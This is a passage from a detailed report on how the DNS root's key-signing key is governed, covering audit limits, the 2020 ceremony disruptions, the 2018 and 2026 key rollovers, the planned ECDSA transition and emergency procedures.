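- processing integrity, meaning that it produces complete, accurate, timely and authorised results.

An auditor can therefore check that ICANN restricted access to the safes, that the HSM required three cards and that staff followed the script. These checks are useful because careless staff could undermine any of the barriers. But the auditor cannot test whether the people holding the cards are honest. The firm offered "reasonable assurance" in its report for 2023 and warned that people can circumvent any system of controls.

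The audit's scope is also limited. ICANN describes the system as beginning when a ceremony starts and ending when it closes. Equinix manages the outermost barriers at both sites, and ICANN lists the controls it expects Equinix to have, such as escorting visitors, but the auditor did not examine those controls.

Other audits cover some of the remaining powers. Grant Thornton examined Verisign's root-signing system for 2025, and IANA commissions a separate audit of the systems that process changes to the root zone. Neither covers the committee's power over the rules. IANA expects the annual audit of the master key to confirm that staff follow its documented procedures. If the committee weakened a rule and staff followed the new version, they would still pass that check, and the auditor could object only if the weaker rule no longer met ICANN's commitments.

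### The charge of theatre

In July 2010, weeks after the first ceremony, Paul Hoffman dismissed the ceremonies on a cryptography mailing list as "security theater", a term for precautions that look impressive but protect very little. Hoffman, director of an industry group called the VPN Consortium, gave no reasons (Hoffman, 2010). He later co-wrote a technical specification for publishing the root's trust anchors.

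He was replying to Thierry Moreau, whose complaint was more specific. Moreau said that only tamper-evident packaging had protected key material when staff took it from the eastern site to the western one. He wanted a group of four or five trusted couriers, three of whom would have to take part. Hoffman compared this to complaining about the shade of red on the theatre's curtains, but Moreau had found a step at which custody depended on far fewer people than in the ceremony room. Current IANA policy requires the couriers to be staff in trusted roles. If temporary shares of the decryption key travel as well, several people must carry them so that no one courier can reassemble the key. IANA has not adopted a threshold of outside couriers.

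Another critic, commenting on a CircleID post about the first ceremony, argued that DNSSEC was important, but not for the reasons ICANN was giving, because SSL (the older name for the encryption browsers use) already authenticated websites. The critic had a point about web browsing, since a browser normally warns a bank's customers if a false DNS answer sends them to an impostor without a valid certificate. However, the companies that issue certificates often rely on the DNS to check who controls a domain, so an attacker who can forge DNS answers may be able to obtain one. The comment was also about the value of DNSSEC in general, and if the root has a master key, somebody has to guard it whatever DNSSEC is most useful for.

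Supporters acknowledge that the ceremony is theatrical, but say the audience serves a purpose. LACNIC, the Latin American internet address registry, titled its own sympathetic account *A Theatrical Plot and a Secret Key*. An Internet Society account repeats the one-in-a-million figure, then adds that the ceremony "has an audit role" as well as making the key harder to use. Kolkman (2016), in *25th DNS Root Key Ceremony*, argued that the internet community needs this transparency before it can trust DNS data. He had taken part in the ceremony, and made two public attestations in the same post. This put his reputation among engineers behind the ceremony, which gave them a reason to trust it that a statement from ICANN alone could not.

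This defence works best against staff who act without the officers, since the officers check their own boxes and bags. Reading the hash aloud would also expose a clumsy substitution of Verisign's keys.

The ceremonies offer much less protection against the conspiracy in ICANN's calculation. Three dishonest officers could use their own cards and later claim that nobody had touched them. The conspirators would still have to reseal the HSM in a bag with the right number and deal with the cameras and alarms. If they managed that, they could sign a counterfeit key set and send it only to resolvers in one country. The four honest officers would find no sign of tampering when they checked their own cards at the next ceremony.

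## The jammed safe and the pandemic ceremony of 2020

From 2010 to 2019, every key ceremony took place on schedule. PTI then faced two emergencies in about ten weeks. In February 2020 a lock failed and delayed the 40th ceremony by three days. In April the pandemic kept the crypto officers at home, and staff opened the officers' deposit boxes without them in the room.

### A lock that would not open

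Ceremony 40 was due to start in El Segundo at 1 p.m. on Wednesday 12 February. The manufacturer was phasing out the locks on the two safes, so staff arranged to replace both beforehand. They changed one without trouble, according to APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), a crypto officer's account. On 11 February they tried to open the other safe, which held one of the HSMs, and its old lock failed. Kim Davies, PTI's president, said in a description published in Kühne's *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* that the lock indicated that someone had dialled the right combination, but the bolt did not retract. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe* (2020) said that community representatives as well as staff were present for the maintenance.

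The next day staff briefed the representatives and agreed that a locksmith would drill the safe on Friday and the ceremony would follow on Saturday. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) named Culpeper as the fallback site. The plan also depended on volunteers being able to stay, and most had allowed only two days for the trip. Three crypto officers, the minimum required, were able to stay.

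The manufacturer's remedy for a failed lock is drilling, which APNIC's author had heard would take a few hours. It took about twenty hours over two days because it triggered anti-burglary mechanisms. The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020) reports that staff guarded the site in shifts. Three cameras filmed the work, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020) includes the footage and an annotated script. The ceremony began at 5 p.m. on Saturday, 76 hours late.

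The delay did no harm, since Verisign already had signatures for the rest of March. Under the present 33-day rule, the deadline would have been 28 February, almost two weeks away. Drilling the safe bypassed only one of the barriers, the safe controller's combination. Three officers still had to unlock their own boxes before anyone could use the key.

### Four options for April

ICANN had scheduled ceremony 41 for 23 April in Culpeper, to sign the keys that Verisign would need from July. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) ranked four ways to proceed:

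| Option | Plan | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A | Meet in Culpeper as planned | Officers might be unable to travel |
| B | Choose another date and use the three Culpeper officers who lived in the United States | A single absence would stop the ceremony |
| C | Use staff near Los Angeles, with the officers taking part remotely | Outsiders would not be in the room |
| D | Stop signing the root zone and ask resolver operators to turn off validation | Many operators would not do so in time, and their users would lose service |

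ICANN set deadlines for moving from one option to the next. Option C would replace B if the ceremony could not take place by 8 May, and D would replace C after 19 June. Only ICANN's Board could choose D.

By 26 March Davies was already concentrating on C. He told a mailing list for DNS operators that about six staff would hold the ceremony, using three officers' credentials. To get the credentials, staff could open the officers' deposit boxes with keys the officers sent in, or drill the boxes. Myasoedov (2020), a subscriber to the list, replied that using the credentials without the representatives present would "shatter confidence in TCR model".

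Another subscriber asked whether three volunteers might come if they had enough protection. Davies (2020) replied in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* that some had withdrawn for personal reasons or because of government or employer restrictions, and that others had no flights. Moonesamy (2020), one of the representatives, confirmed that his country had suspended flights abroad.

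ICANN listed the objection about confidence among the risks. It promised to keep to audit standards, publish the usual records and let remote participants interrupt with questions. According to ICANN's *Minutes* (2020), every director present approved the contingency plans on 16 April, after Davies told them that C was the likely choice.

### Who held the officers' keys

The officers began sending their keys before the Board voted. On 14 April, Davies (2020) wrote in *Update on KSK Ceremony 41* that four officers were sending theirs to four "trusted surrogates" in the Los Angeles area. Only three keys were needed, so PTI had one to spare.

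Each officer wrapped a key in opaque material, presumably because a photograph can be enough to copy one, and sealed it in a tamper-evident bag. Each package went to a different member of staff. Staff were to keep the bags sealed until the ceremony, so that the officers could watch them being opened and check that their keys were as they had left them. Afterwards, four staff members would arrange separate couriers to return the keys. The Register reported that PTI had considered drilling the boxes, but after its experience in February, it preferred to have the keys sent by post.

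Seven people were to be in the room, according to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*. The officers, who lived in places ranging from Uruguay to Tanzania, would follow by video and could take part through a private chat channel. Two days before the ceremony, Murphy (2020) reported in *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says* that the outside auditor and Verisign would also watch remotely. A signing normally requires six staff, so seven people could not have filled every role and also provided four separate surrogates. Some probably did two jobs, unless some surrogates handed over their packages and stayed outside.

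ICANN's method for estimating collusion does not account for how independent the people are of one another. With a 5% rate of dishonesty, the chance that at least three people are dishonest is about 0.0005 among four surrogates and 0.0038 among seven officers. By this measure, staff custody was nearly eight times safer, even before allowing for anyone who did two jobs. But the four surrogates worked for the same organisation, so they were far less independent of one another than the officers.

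The remote officers could see whether their bags were intact and whether staff followed the script. They could object, and everyone watching would know if staff ignored them. But they could not stop the ceremony by taking their keys and leaving, as an officer in the room can.

### Signing nine months at once

Nobody knew when the officers would be able to travel again, so PTI signed for three quarters at ceremony 41. The Board's plan had proposed two, but ICANN extended it to three after hearing from the representatives. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020) lists three signing logs, one for each quarter, with starting times twelve minutes apart.

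The last two quarters went past the normal limit of 180 days between signing and expiry. Under the usual pattern of ten-day slots, the dates work out as follows:

| Quarter signed on 23 April 2020 | Last signature expires | Days after the ceremony | Earliest release under the 180-day limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2020 | 10 October 2020 | 170 | At once |
| October–December 2020 | 10 January 2021 | 262 | 14 July 2020 |
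| January–March 2021 | 12 April 2021 | 354 | 14 October 2020 |

PTI kept the later sets of signatures out of reach of anyone who might steal a ZSK, and released them to Verisign in stages. If Verisign had discovered in August that a thief had copied its key for early 2021, PTI could have made the stolen key useless by destroying the unreleased signatures. PTI would then have needed another ceremony to sign a replacement, which it was trying to avoid. On 16 November, Pavez (2020), the cryptographic key manager, announced that Verisign had received the last set.

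The Policy Management Authority, ICANN's internal rule-making committee, had made all this possible at a meeting on 6 April. The revised documents are dated 7 April. They added a procedure for signing further ahead when later ceremonies might be impossible, and allowed it to override the 180-day limit. ICANN did not have to hold a public consultation, but staff consulted the representatives, the auditor, Verisign and several technical mailing lists.

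The Board's resolution in April publicly promised secure storage of withheld signatures and their release on the normal schedule, but the detailed rules came later. IANA's change log shows that the committee added the rules for storing the signatures, and for who must approve them, on 4 November, after PTI had been holding such signatures for more than six months.

Staff-only ceremonies were an older idea, and ICANN told its Board that it had designed the sites to allow them after a disaster. The power to sign far in advance was new, and the committee created it sixteen days before PTI used it.

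### The exception continues

In December 2020 the Board extended the arrangement for another year. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for 2021 Key Signing Key Ceremonies* (2020) described feedback on the April ceremony as "universally positive". Although ICANN was summarizing feedback on its own work, confidence does not seem to have collapsed as Myasoedov feared it would.

Ceremony 42 took place in El Segundo on 11 February 2021. Pavez (2020) had announced that seven local staff would attend. The staff again signed for three quarters, from April to December, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 42* (2021). PTI returned to signing one quarter at a time with ceremony 43 that October and has done so since.

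The 42nd ceremony took place 294 days after the 41st, and the 43rd took place 245 days after the 42nd, compared with the usual three months. PTI did not use the key at Culpeper between November 2019 and October 2021, so the officers there went 23 months without a signing ceremony at which to inspect their cards. Signing in advance reduced the number of risky gatherings, but it also removed several occasions for outsiders to check for tampering.

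### The rules for the next emergency

Under ICANN's practice statement, PTI's management may approve emergency departures from normal controls, called "variances". Staff must document and announce them, keep a proper record of who has had custody of each item, and leave sensitive work to people in trusted roles. Under the key management policy, the committee must also approve and record any deviation from that policy.

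If too few crypto officers can come but at least one site is open, staff follow IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025):

1. They tell the officers that a ceremony is necessary, and postpone it if the existing signatures will last long enough.
2. If it cannot wait, they arrange for officers to send their keys, provided there is time to do so with a secure chain of custody.
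3. If they cannot get the keys, they drill the deposit boxes. They must film the event and sign statements about what happened.
4. They sign Verisign's keys. Once enough officers can attend in person, they hold an extra ceremony to sign a new request and give the officers new box keys.

The new box keys are an improvement on the plan for April 2020, which was to return the officers' old keys. If someone had copied an old key in transit, the copy would still have worked.

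If neither site is accessible, staff generate a temporary master key on an HSM elsewhere and publish a new trust anchor, which every validating resolver then has to obtain.

Signing unusually far ahead requires the consent of both PTI and Verisign, including approval from senior executives on each side, so Verisign can block it. Verisign cannot veto drilling the boxes, and the crypto officers have no formal vote on either decision. The emergency procedure does not require a Board vote, although ICANN held one in 2020.

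### Availability against divided control

A three-of-seven rule can tolerate four absences, which is ample when people miss ceremonies for unrelated reasons, but the pandemic kept people away at the same time. ICANN had spread the officers around the world to make them harder to corrupt or coerce, which also made it difficult to bring them together. Choosing officers who lived near the sites would have solved the travel problem, but it would have put more of them within reach of one government.

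The case for the exception is strong. Without new signatures, validating resolvers would have begun rejecting answers from the root in July 2020, and their users would have lost access to ordinary websites. Requiring outsiders to be present without exception would have caused the outage that the ceremonies are meant to help prevent. Four officers also chose to send their keys, so PTI did not have to take their share of control by force.

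However, they made that choice knowing that staff could drill the boxes if they refused. ICANN also decided there was an emergency, changed the rules through its own committee and supplied the people who held the keys. The live video and published logs made misconduct easier to detect but gave outsiders no way to prevent it.

The emergency procedure does not distinguish between reasons for officers' absence. It covers "unforeseen events beyond the control" of the operator, and PTI could argue that a boycott fits that description. If five officers at a site stayed away because they objected to PTI's actions, staff might be able to open the boxes and continue. ICANN's volunteers have accepted this arrangement, perhaps because they broadly trust the staff. Rivals sharing a key would have more reason to fear that one of them, or the custodian, would declare an emergency to get around a veto.

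Davies raised several ways to reduce the conflict, each with a drawback. A site outside the United States might be easier for some officers to reach, but it would be another place to defend. Adding sites to the rotation would also leave each one idle for longer, giving an intruder more time to work unnoticed. Officers could take part from home if they held electronic shares of control rather than metal keys, but that would mean redesigning a system built on physical separation. PTI could also publish a standby key in advance, so that resolvers would already trust it in an emergency. It would have to guard that key as well as the main one, but in a different place so that a single disaster could not destroy both.

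## Replacing the root key in 2018 and 2026, and changing its algorithm

PTI can generate a new master key in a single ceremony, but replacing the old one takes years because PTI has no complete list of the world's validating resolvers and no access to them. It has to publish the new key, give resolvers time to adopt it and then switch, without knowing exactly which users will lose service.

### How a resolver learns to trust a new key

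Most validating resolvers update their own trust anchors by following RFC 5011, a standard that Michael StJohns wrote in 2007. Its central idea is that the old key vouches for the new one. Arends (2026), in *Root KSK Rollover 2026*, an ICANN presentation for network operators, outlined the sequence before the latest replacement. With the resolver's part filled in, it runs as follows:

1. PTI adds the new key to the root's published key set. The old key still signs the set, so resolvers can check that the addition is genuine.
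2. A resolver that sees the new key starts a 30-day timer. If a correctly signed key set arrives without the new key during that time, the resolver cancels the timer. Otherwise it adds the key to its trust anchors when the timer runs out.
3. PTI switches to signing the key set with the new key. The old key stays in the set but no longer signs it.
4. PTI publishes the old key with a "revoke" marker and uses that key one last time to sign the set. A resolver that sees the marker stops trusting the old key at once.

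Under the rule Huston quotes, the timer runs for 30 days or for as long as a resolver may store the key set, whichever is longer. At the root the storage period is only two days, so the 30 days apply. The wait ensures that a resolver sees the new key in at least two correctly signed sets before trusting it.

The wait also makes it harder for a thief to exploit a stolen old key. The thief could sign a counterfeit key set that includes their own key, but would then have to keep genuine key sets from reaching the resolver for a month, because a single genuine set without the false key would cancel the timer.

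For KSK-2024, the key now in use, the dates are:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | IANA publishes the key on its website |
| 11 January 2025 | The key appears in the root zone, under the old key's signature |
| 10 February 2025 | The first resolvers finish their 30-day wait |
| 11 October 2026 | The key takes over the signing |
| 11 January 2027 | PTI is due to revoke the old key, KSK-2017 |

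PTI schedules KSK changes in the root zone for the 11th because Verisign changes the ZSK at the start of the quarter, and PTI avoids changing the KSK in the same ten-day slot.

PTI can reverse any stage before revocation, so staff run the signing program several times at a ceremony during a replacement. One of the extra sets of signatures is for use if PTI has already reverted when the next quarter begins. ICANN would then leave the root in that state indefinitely while staff studied the problem and planned a new attempt. Revocation is final because many resolvers will have discarded the old key within days. If trouble appears at that stage, PTI can only remove the old key sooner.

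### The postponement of 2017

ICANN first planned to replace the original key, KSK-2010, in October 2017. In the months before that date, engineers began receiving reports from resolvers about which keys the resolvers trusted. Under RFC 8145, then a new standard, a resolver can send the root servers a query containing the identification numbers of its trust anchors. For instance, a query for "_ta-4f66-9728" means that the resolver trusts KSK-2017 and KSK-2024, whose numbers, 20326 and 38696, appear in the query in hexadecimal.

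Only a small group of resolvers sent these signals in 2017, and engineers had trouble interpreting them. Wessels and Arends (2026) recall in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* that some resolvers reported keys that nobody had used at the root. Others sometimes reported the new key and sometimes only the old one, which could happen if several resolvers shared an internet address. ICANN postponed the change for a year.

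During that year, staff contacted resolver operators who seemed to lack the new key, and software developers who had not added it to their software. PTI switched to the new key in October 2018. Wessels and Arends report a few disruptions that better preparation could have prevented, but no sign that the update mechanism had failed. ICANN said soon afterwards that it had heard of only two internet providers whose outages might have been connected with the change, and that it had not yet found the cause of either outage.

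It's hard to say whether ICANN needed the extra year. Many of the signals were probably false alarms, but the search they prompted found programs that lacked the key. Waiting meant ICANN used an ageing key for another year, but switching too early could have cut off people whose providers didn't know a change was coming.

PTI revoked KSK-2010 in 2019, yet some resolvers still trust it. They made up about 0.5% of resolvers sending signals in March 2025, according to Huston, and about 3.5% in July 2026, according to Wessels and Arends. Huston suggests that operating system updates may still include the old key. These resolvers work normally, so their operators have no reason to notice. But anyone who obtained or worked out the private half of KSK-2010 could deceive them, with no time limit.

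### The key that PTI abandoned

After 2018, ICANN intended to replace the key every three years. The pandemic interrupted that plan, and PTI did not return to normal ceremonies until 2022. It generated a successor, KSK-2023, the following year. The manufacturer's support for the HSMs that held KSK-2023 would have ended while the key was still in use, so PTI retired the key before it had signed anything. PTI then moved to HSMs from a different manufacturer and generated KSK-2024.

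The first two keys each served for about eight years. The second replacement was delayed because a supplier decided to stop supporting a product, not because of the keyholders.

KSK-2024 spent 21 months in the root zone before it signed anything there. IANA called this a standby period and expected it to give software vendors ample time to distribute the key. The period also gave some protection against the loss of KSK-2017. From February 2025, most resolvers that reported their keys trusted both, so if every copy of KSK-2017 had failed, PTI could have switched to KSK-2024 without waiting for resolvers to trust it. The two keys also used HSMs from different manufacturers, so a fault in one product line would not necessarily have disabled both.

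In January 2027, PTI will revoke KSK-2017, leaving KSK-2024 as the only master key that resolvers generally trust, with no backup. Under ICANN's present plan, the next key will not appear in the root zone until 2028 at the earliest, assuming each preparatory phase takes a quarter.

### Finding out what resolvers trust

The signals were much clearer before the second replacement. The share of reporting resolvers that trusted KSK-2024 jumped in February 2025, when the 30-day timers ran out, and reached about 90% by March. After about 500 days it was above 95%. Wessels and Arends found that adoption of KSK-2017 had followed almost the same curve, apart from a temporary dip.

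These percentages are shares of resolvers, and a resolver may serve millions of people or one laptop. They also omit resolvers that don't send signals, which probably run older software on average and may be more likely to have missed the new key. Some queries pass through several machines on their way to a root server, so it is hard to tell which machine's trust anchors they describe.

Huston tried to count users with a second method, RFC 8509, in which the resolver's answer reveals what it trusts. A user's computer looks up a specially constructed name that contains a key's identification number. A resolver that supports the test responds in one of these ways:

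| Name looked up | If the resolver trusts the key | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with "root-key-sentinel-is-ta" | Normal answer | Error |
| Starts with "root-key-sentinel-not-ta" | Error | Normal answer |

A resolver that doesn't support the test answers queries for both names normally, so Huston first tried the names with KSK-2017, which every working resolver had to trust at the time, to find out which users' resolvers supported the test. He then tried them with KSK-2024. APNIC ran the lookups through online advertisements to reach a large sample of ordinary users every day.

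In April 2026, only about 17% of users behind validating resolvers gave a result showing trust in KSK-2024. Among users whose resolvers appeared to support the test, slightly less than half did. On 20 April Huston added the "not-ta" name for KSK-2024, so each result needed two consistent answers. The share showing trust fell to 12%, and another 7% clearly showed distrust. Many of the remaining users gave contradictory answers.

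Huston thought these results improbable and blamed the test. When a computer receives an error from one resolver, it normally tries another, which may not support the test. Adding a fourth lookup also seems to have made more browsers give up before finishing. Huston estimated that 35% of internet users relied entirely on validating resolvers. Taken at face value, the results meant that 7% of this group, or about one internet user in forty, would lose service in October. He did not offer this as a forecast, and concluded that "we just don't know" how ready resolvers were.

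Individuals could still test their own resolvers. Five days before the switch, Cloudflare's *The keys to the Internet change on October 11, 2026* (2026) explained how, using the same method. An operator could also look for key 38696 in the resolver's configuration. Wessels and Arends advised operators to check that the resolver had permission to save new keys to disk, since automatic updating depends on it.

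### The switch of 11 October 2026

KSK-2024 took over at 14:00 UTC on a Sunday. Four days later, ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned, though it was still assessing reports that some systems were affected, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, Japan's domain registry.

*Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, from the German trade newsletter Domain Brief, reported that Google's and Cloudflare's public resolvers were both validating correctly on the Monday morning, although Google's was still using a stored key set with the old signature. By Tuesday morning, nobody had reported a problem with the change on the main mailing list for DNS operators, but the newsletter found two complaints elsewhere. An administrator of mail servers running Ubuntu 22.04 or older wrote that signed domains had stopped resolving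 on Sunday and that email was stuck. An owner of an ASUS router reported that its firmware contained only the old key, so lookups failed whenever validation was on.

A device like that router can't repair itself. RFC 5011 works only while the old key signs the key set that contains the new one, and that stopped on 11 October. A resolver that was switched off for the previous 21 months, or that someone installs today from an old disk image, needs a software update or a person to add the key.

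Public complaints are an incomplete measure of the damage. An operator who finds that every lookup is failing can restore service in minutes by turning validation off, and may never report the problem. This leaves users without the protection the key provides. Even so, a failure affecting one internet user in forty would have been hard to miss. Either Huston's test had misclassified many resolvers, or their operators updated them between April and October.

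### From RSA to ECDSA

All the root's keys so far have used RSA, a signature algorithm from the 1970s. ICANN wants the next one to use ECDSA, a newer elliptic-curve algorithm that produces much shorter signatures. In 2021, an outside review recommended that ICANN plan for a change of algorithm. ICANN published a study of the options in 2024 and a detailed proposal in February 2026.

Cryptographers measure an algorithm's strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles an attacker's work. ICANN's Security and Stability Advisory Committee (SSAC, 2026) rates the root's current 2048-bit RSA keys at 112 bits and the proposed ECDSA keys at 128, which makes the ECDSA keys about 65,000 times harder to break with an ordinary computer. Most resolver software already supports ECDSA, and the operators of .com, .net and .gov have adopted it.

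Changing the algorithm is more complicated than changing the key. DNSSEC's rules require a zone that publishes a key for an algorithm to sign all its data with that algorithm. Verisign must therefore change the ZSK at the same time, and the whole root zone must carry two sets of signatures during the transition. ICANN divides the work into eight phases:

| Phase | What happens | Can ICANN go back? |
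|---|---|---|
| AA | PTI generates the ECDSA key at one site, in the second quarter of 2027 | Nothing has changed in the root zone |
| BB | PTI copies it to the HSMs at the other site | Nothing has changed in the root zone |
| CC | PTI prepares the first ECDSA signatures | Nothing has changed in the root zone |
| DD | The root zone carries ECDSA signatures, but not the keys needed to check them | Yes |
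| EE | The root zone carries both sets of keys and signatures for about two years | Yes |
| FF | PTI revokes the RSA key, which disappears from the zone 70 days later | No |
| GG | PTI destroys the RSA key at one site | No |
| HH | PTI destroys it at the other site, in the third quarter of 2030 | No |

ICANN included Phase DD to publish the new signatures before the new key, although nobody can use them until the key appears. Resolvers store data for different lengths of time, so if both appeared together, a resolver might fetch the new key while it still had older data with only an RSA signature. A strict resolver could then reject the older data. Publishing the signatures first gives them time to reach every resolver's cache.

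The double signatures also make the root's answers longer. Many resolvers accept no more than 1,232 bytes in an ordinary reply. If an answer is longer, the server sends a shortened version and the resolver has to ask again over TCP, which is slower. To keep answers within this limit, ICANN intends to reduce Verisign's RSA keys from 2048 bits to 1536 for about three years.

The reduction to 1536-bit keys was the most disputed part of the proposal. SSAC estimates that a 1536-bit key provides about 96 bits of security, making it about 65,000 times easier to break than the keys Verisign uses now. The US standards institute, NIST, recommends at least 2048 bits. SSAC accepted the reduction because each key is public for only about 110 days. An attacker who broke a key after that would gain little, since the master key's signatures endorsing it would have expired. An attacker who secretly obtained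 the public key before Verisign published it would have about 193 days to break it. That is less than twice as long, so it would reduce the key's security by less than one bit.

In April 2026 SSAC judged that nobody could break such a key in the time available, but it still asked ICANN to publish an estimate of the computing power and time an attack would need. ICANN answered that the 110-day limit was reason enough, at least "under current capabilities", and did not include the estimate among its promised next steps. An estimate would have let outsiders judge how much methods of attack could improve before the plan became unsafe.

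### Who was consulted, and who decided

ICANN received twelve comments on the proposal, which it summarises in its *Public Comment Summary Report* (2026). Three organisations supported the proposal: the committee that represents root server operators, a group of domain registries, and Verisign. Four individuals supported it with recommendations, and another four objected to parts of it. SSAC supported the overall goal but questioned the schedule. ICANN noted that it had heard little from the people who write and run resolvers, whose systems would stop working if the change went wrong.

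Several commenters wanted Verisign to move the ZSK to ECDSA first, which would have avoided the weaker RSA keys. StJohns, who wrote RFC 5011, set out a detailed sequence for this. He and SSAC both recognised that it would break the rule about matching algorithms. ICANN thought that well-known resolver programs would probably handle the mismatch, but was unwilling to risk failures in older ones. ICANN has the better argument here, because it can calculate the risk from a shorter key but can't find out in advance how every neglected resolver will behave.

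StJohns also argued that 70 days was too short to display the "revoke" marker, and wanted two or three times as long. ICANN replied that resolvers discard the old key as soon as they see the marker, and that their stored copies of the key set last only days. This answers the objection for resolvers that are running normally, but not for a machine that is switched off for those 70 days or for software that a vendor keeps shipping with the old key inside.

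SSAC asked why phase EE should last two years when resolvers need only 30 days to learn a key. It suggested moving on once enough resolvers had adopted the new key. Two other commenters wanted a similar test before PTI removed the old key. ICANN refused both proposals because, after the first replacement, the signals had shown that resolvers were abandoning KSK-2010, but then the queries gradually rose again. ICANN added that some operators install keys by hand or wait for a vendor's update, which can take months or years.

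Some commenters worried about the alternative signatures that PTI prepares in case it has to reverse a phase, because someone who obtained an old set might be able to use it after the root had moved to a later phase. One commenter called the practice "cryptographic stockpiling". ICANN said its existing controls covered these files and took the concern "under advisement". The signatures expire, which limits how long a stolen set would be useful.

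ICANN made no structural changes to the plan, but it accepted SSAC's complaint that the plan gave no criteria for extending a phase, and promised to publish some. It also promised more help for operators in developing countries and software that simulates the transition.

ICANN had the authority to decide. SSAC cannot enforce its advice, and the other commenters had no vote. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) assigns all critical decisions about the key to the Policy Management Authority, the committee of ICANN and PTI officials. In practice ICANN also needs Verisign to generate the new ZSKs and sign the zone twice. Verisign supplied the data in support of the 1536-bit keys, so the two agreed here.

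### The next change after that

A large quantum computer could work out private keys from public ones under both RSA and ECDSA, so switching to ECDSA will not protect the root against one. ICANN (2022) warned that the owner of such a machine could impersonate any signed zone, "even the root", though it thought at the time that the danger might be decades away.

In October, Antipov (2026) reported in *Квантовые компьютеры еще не ломают DNS, но времени осталось 3-5 лет* that John Crain, ICANN's chief technology officer, used to expect about ten years to prepare for quantum computers and now thinks it could be three to five. ICANN also revised its technical advice in May 2026. It had previously said that DNSSEC's engineers might not need to deal with the problem for many years, but now urges them to start choosing algorithms much sooner. ICANN cited recent progress in quantum computing and said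 that the industry was moving its deadlines from the mid-2030s to before 2030.

ICANN has changed its advice about preparing for quantum computers but has not announced a change to the ECDSA schedule. Domain Brief reported in the same month that ICANN would carry out the ECDSA proposal unchanged. If both timetables hold, PTI will finish moving to ECDSA in 2030, at about the time it needs to replace ECDSA.

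There is still a case for switching to ECDSA. PTI has never changed the root's algorithm, and the first attempt will be safer with one that resolvers already support. ECDSA's shorter signatures would also leave more room for a second set during the next transition, which will help because quantum-resistant algorithms often have much larger keys or signatures. ICANN is already weakening Verisign's keys to keep answers within 1,232 bytes, and Crain expects that preparing the DNS for heavier use of TCP will take several years.

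The root has more reason to hurry than most signed zones because its master key has to withstand attack for most of a decade. Huston points out that ordinary DNSSEC keys are in use for a year or two at most, so their owners only have to worry about the computers of the near future.

### Replacing the key in an emergency

A planned replacement gives resolvers nearly two years to prepare. If someone steals the master key, or every copy stops working, PTI must publish an interim trust anchor within 48 hours, give operators at least 30 days to adopt it, and hold a ceremony within 90 days to generate a permanent successor. Resolvers may therefore have to change keys twice in a few months.

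What happens next depends on whether PTI still has the old key:

| | Thief has a copy, PTI still has the key | Nobody can use the key |
|---|---|---|
| Can the old key vouch for a new one? | Yes | No |
| Can resolvers update automatically? | Yes, after 30 days | No, operators must add the new key by hand |
| Can PTI revoke the old key? | Yes, and it must | No |

If PTI revoked a stolen key immediately, resolvers would drop it before they had learned to trust another. IANA instead provides for revoking it after the 30 days' notice, but until then resolvers still trust a key that the thief can use. If resolvers already trusted a standby key, PTI could revoke the stolen one at once, so the gap after January 2027 also matters in the case of theft.

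Loss is less dangerous at first because no attacker has the key and Verisign still holds signatures it can use. But the automatic mechanism no longer works, and there is some evidence that operators act slowly without it. IANA published KSK-2024 on its website in July 2024, almost six months before it appeared in the root zone. In that time only a small number of resolvers trusted it, most likely because their operators had installed it by hand. An emergency would get far more attention, but ICANN thinks manual updates can take months or years, and operators would have about one month after a loss.

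They would also have to check that the new key was genuine. They could not use the old key to authenticate it, so they would depend on IANA's website, announcements and people they knew. An impostor could exploit the confusion by announcing a false emergency or a false replacement key.

IANA's plan lists a "broken algorithm" as another way to lose control of the key. This would be harder to deal with than a theft, since a new RSA key would be no safer than the old one. PTI's current HSMs can generate ECDSA keys, and most resolvers could use those keys. But the emergency plan has no separate procedure for changing the algorithm, and ICANN has allowed more than three years to make that change carefully.

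### Can resolver operators refuse?

Resolver operators can choose their own trust anchor, which is in principle a check on PTI, but RFC 5011 weakens that check by making acceptance of a new key automatic. A resolver cannot verify whether outsiders attended the ceremony or whether PTI followed its rules. Whoever controls the current key can therefore choose its successor, and the resolver will accept it unless its operator intervenes.

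There is no alternative root key, so an operator who rejects the new one can keep the service running only by turning off validation. This exposes users to forged answers from anyone.

Developers have more influence than most operators. A few programs, including BIND, Unbound, PowerDNS Recursor and Knot Resolver, do much of the world's validation. If their developers jointly refused to distribute a new key and disabled automatic updating, PTI would find it very hard to proceed. They have never done this, and seem unlikely to without a serious scandal.

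In 2017, ICANN postponed the replacement because many resolvers might not have had the new key, which shows how resolvers constrain PTI in practice. Nobody was objecting to the key. Neglect caused the delay, and a few refusals on principle would probably have gone unnoticed. ICANN still decided how long to wait, and in 2026 it declined to make the next replacement depend on any measured level of adoption.

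This arrangement suits the root, where most operators want the same thing from the key and few have time to think about it. Parties who distrusted one another would need the opposite default, with each receiver keeping the old key until the receiver's owner deliberately approved the new one.

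## How oversight of IANA left the United States government in 2016

Until 30 September 2016, NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, had to authorise every change to the root zone. It also had to authorise the signatures from each key ceremony before Verisign could use them. NTIA could block changes but held no key to sign them with. It gave up both authorisation powers after two and a half years of planning.

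### Jon Postel and the early contracts

The IANA functions began in 1972 as a service that one computer scientist, Jon Postel, provided to other engineers. In the 1990s he was still running them at the University of Southern California, under a contract with the Defense Department. The company Network Solutions kept the master copy of the root zone under a separate contract with the National Science Foundation, and the other root servers copied the file from its machine.

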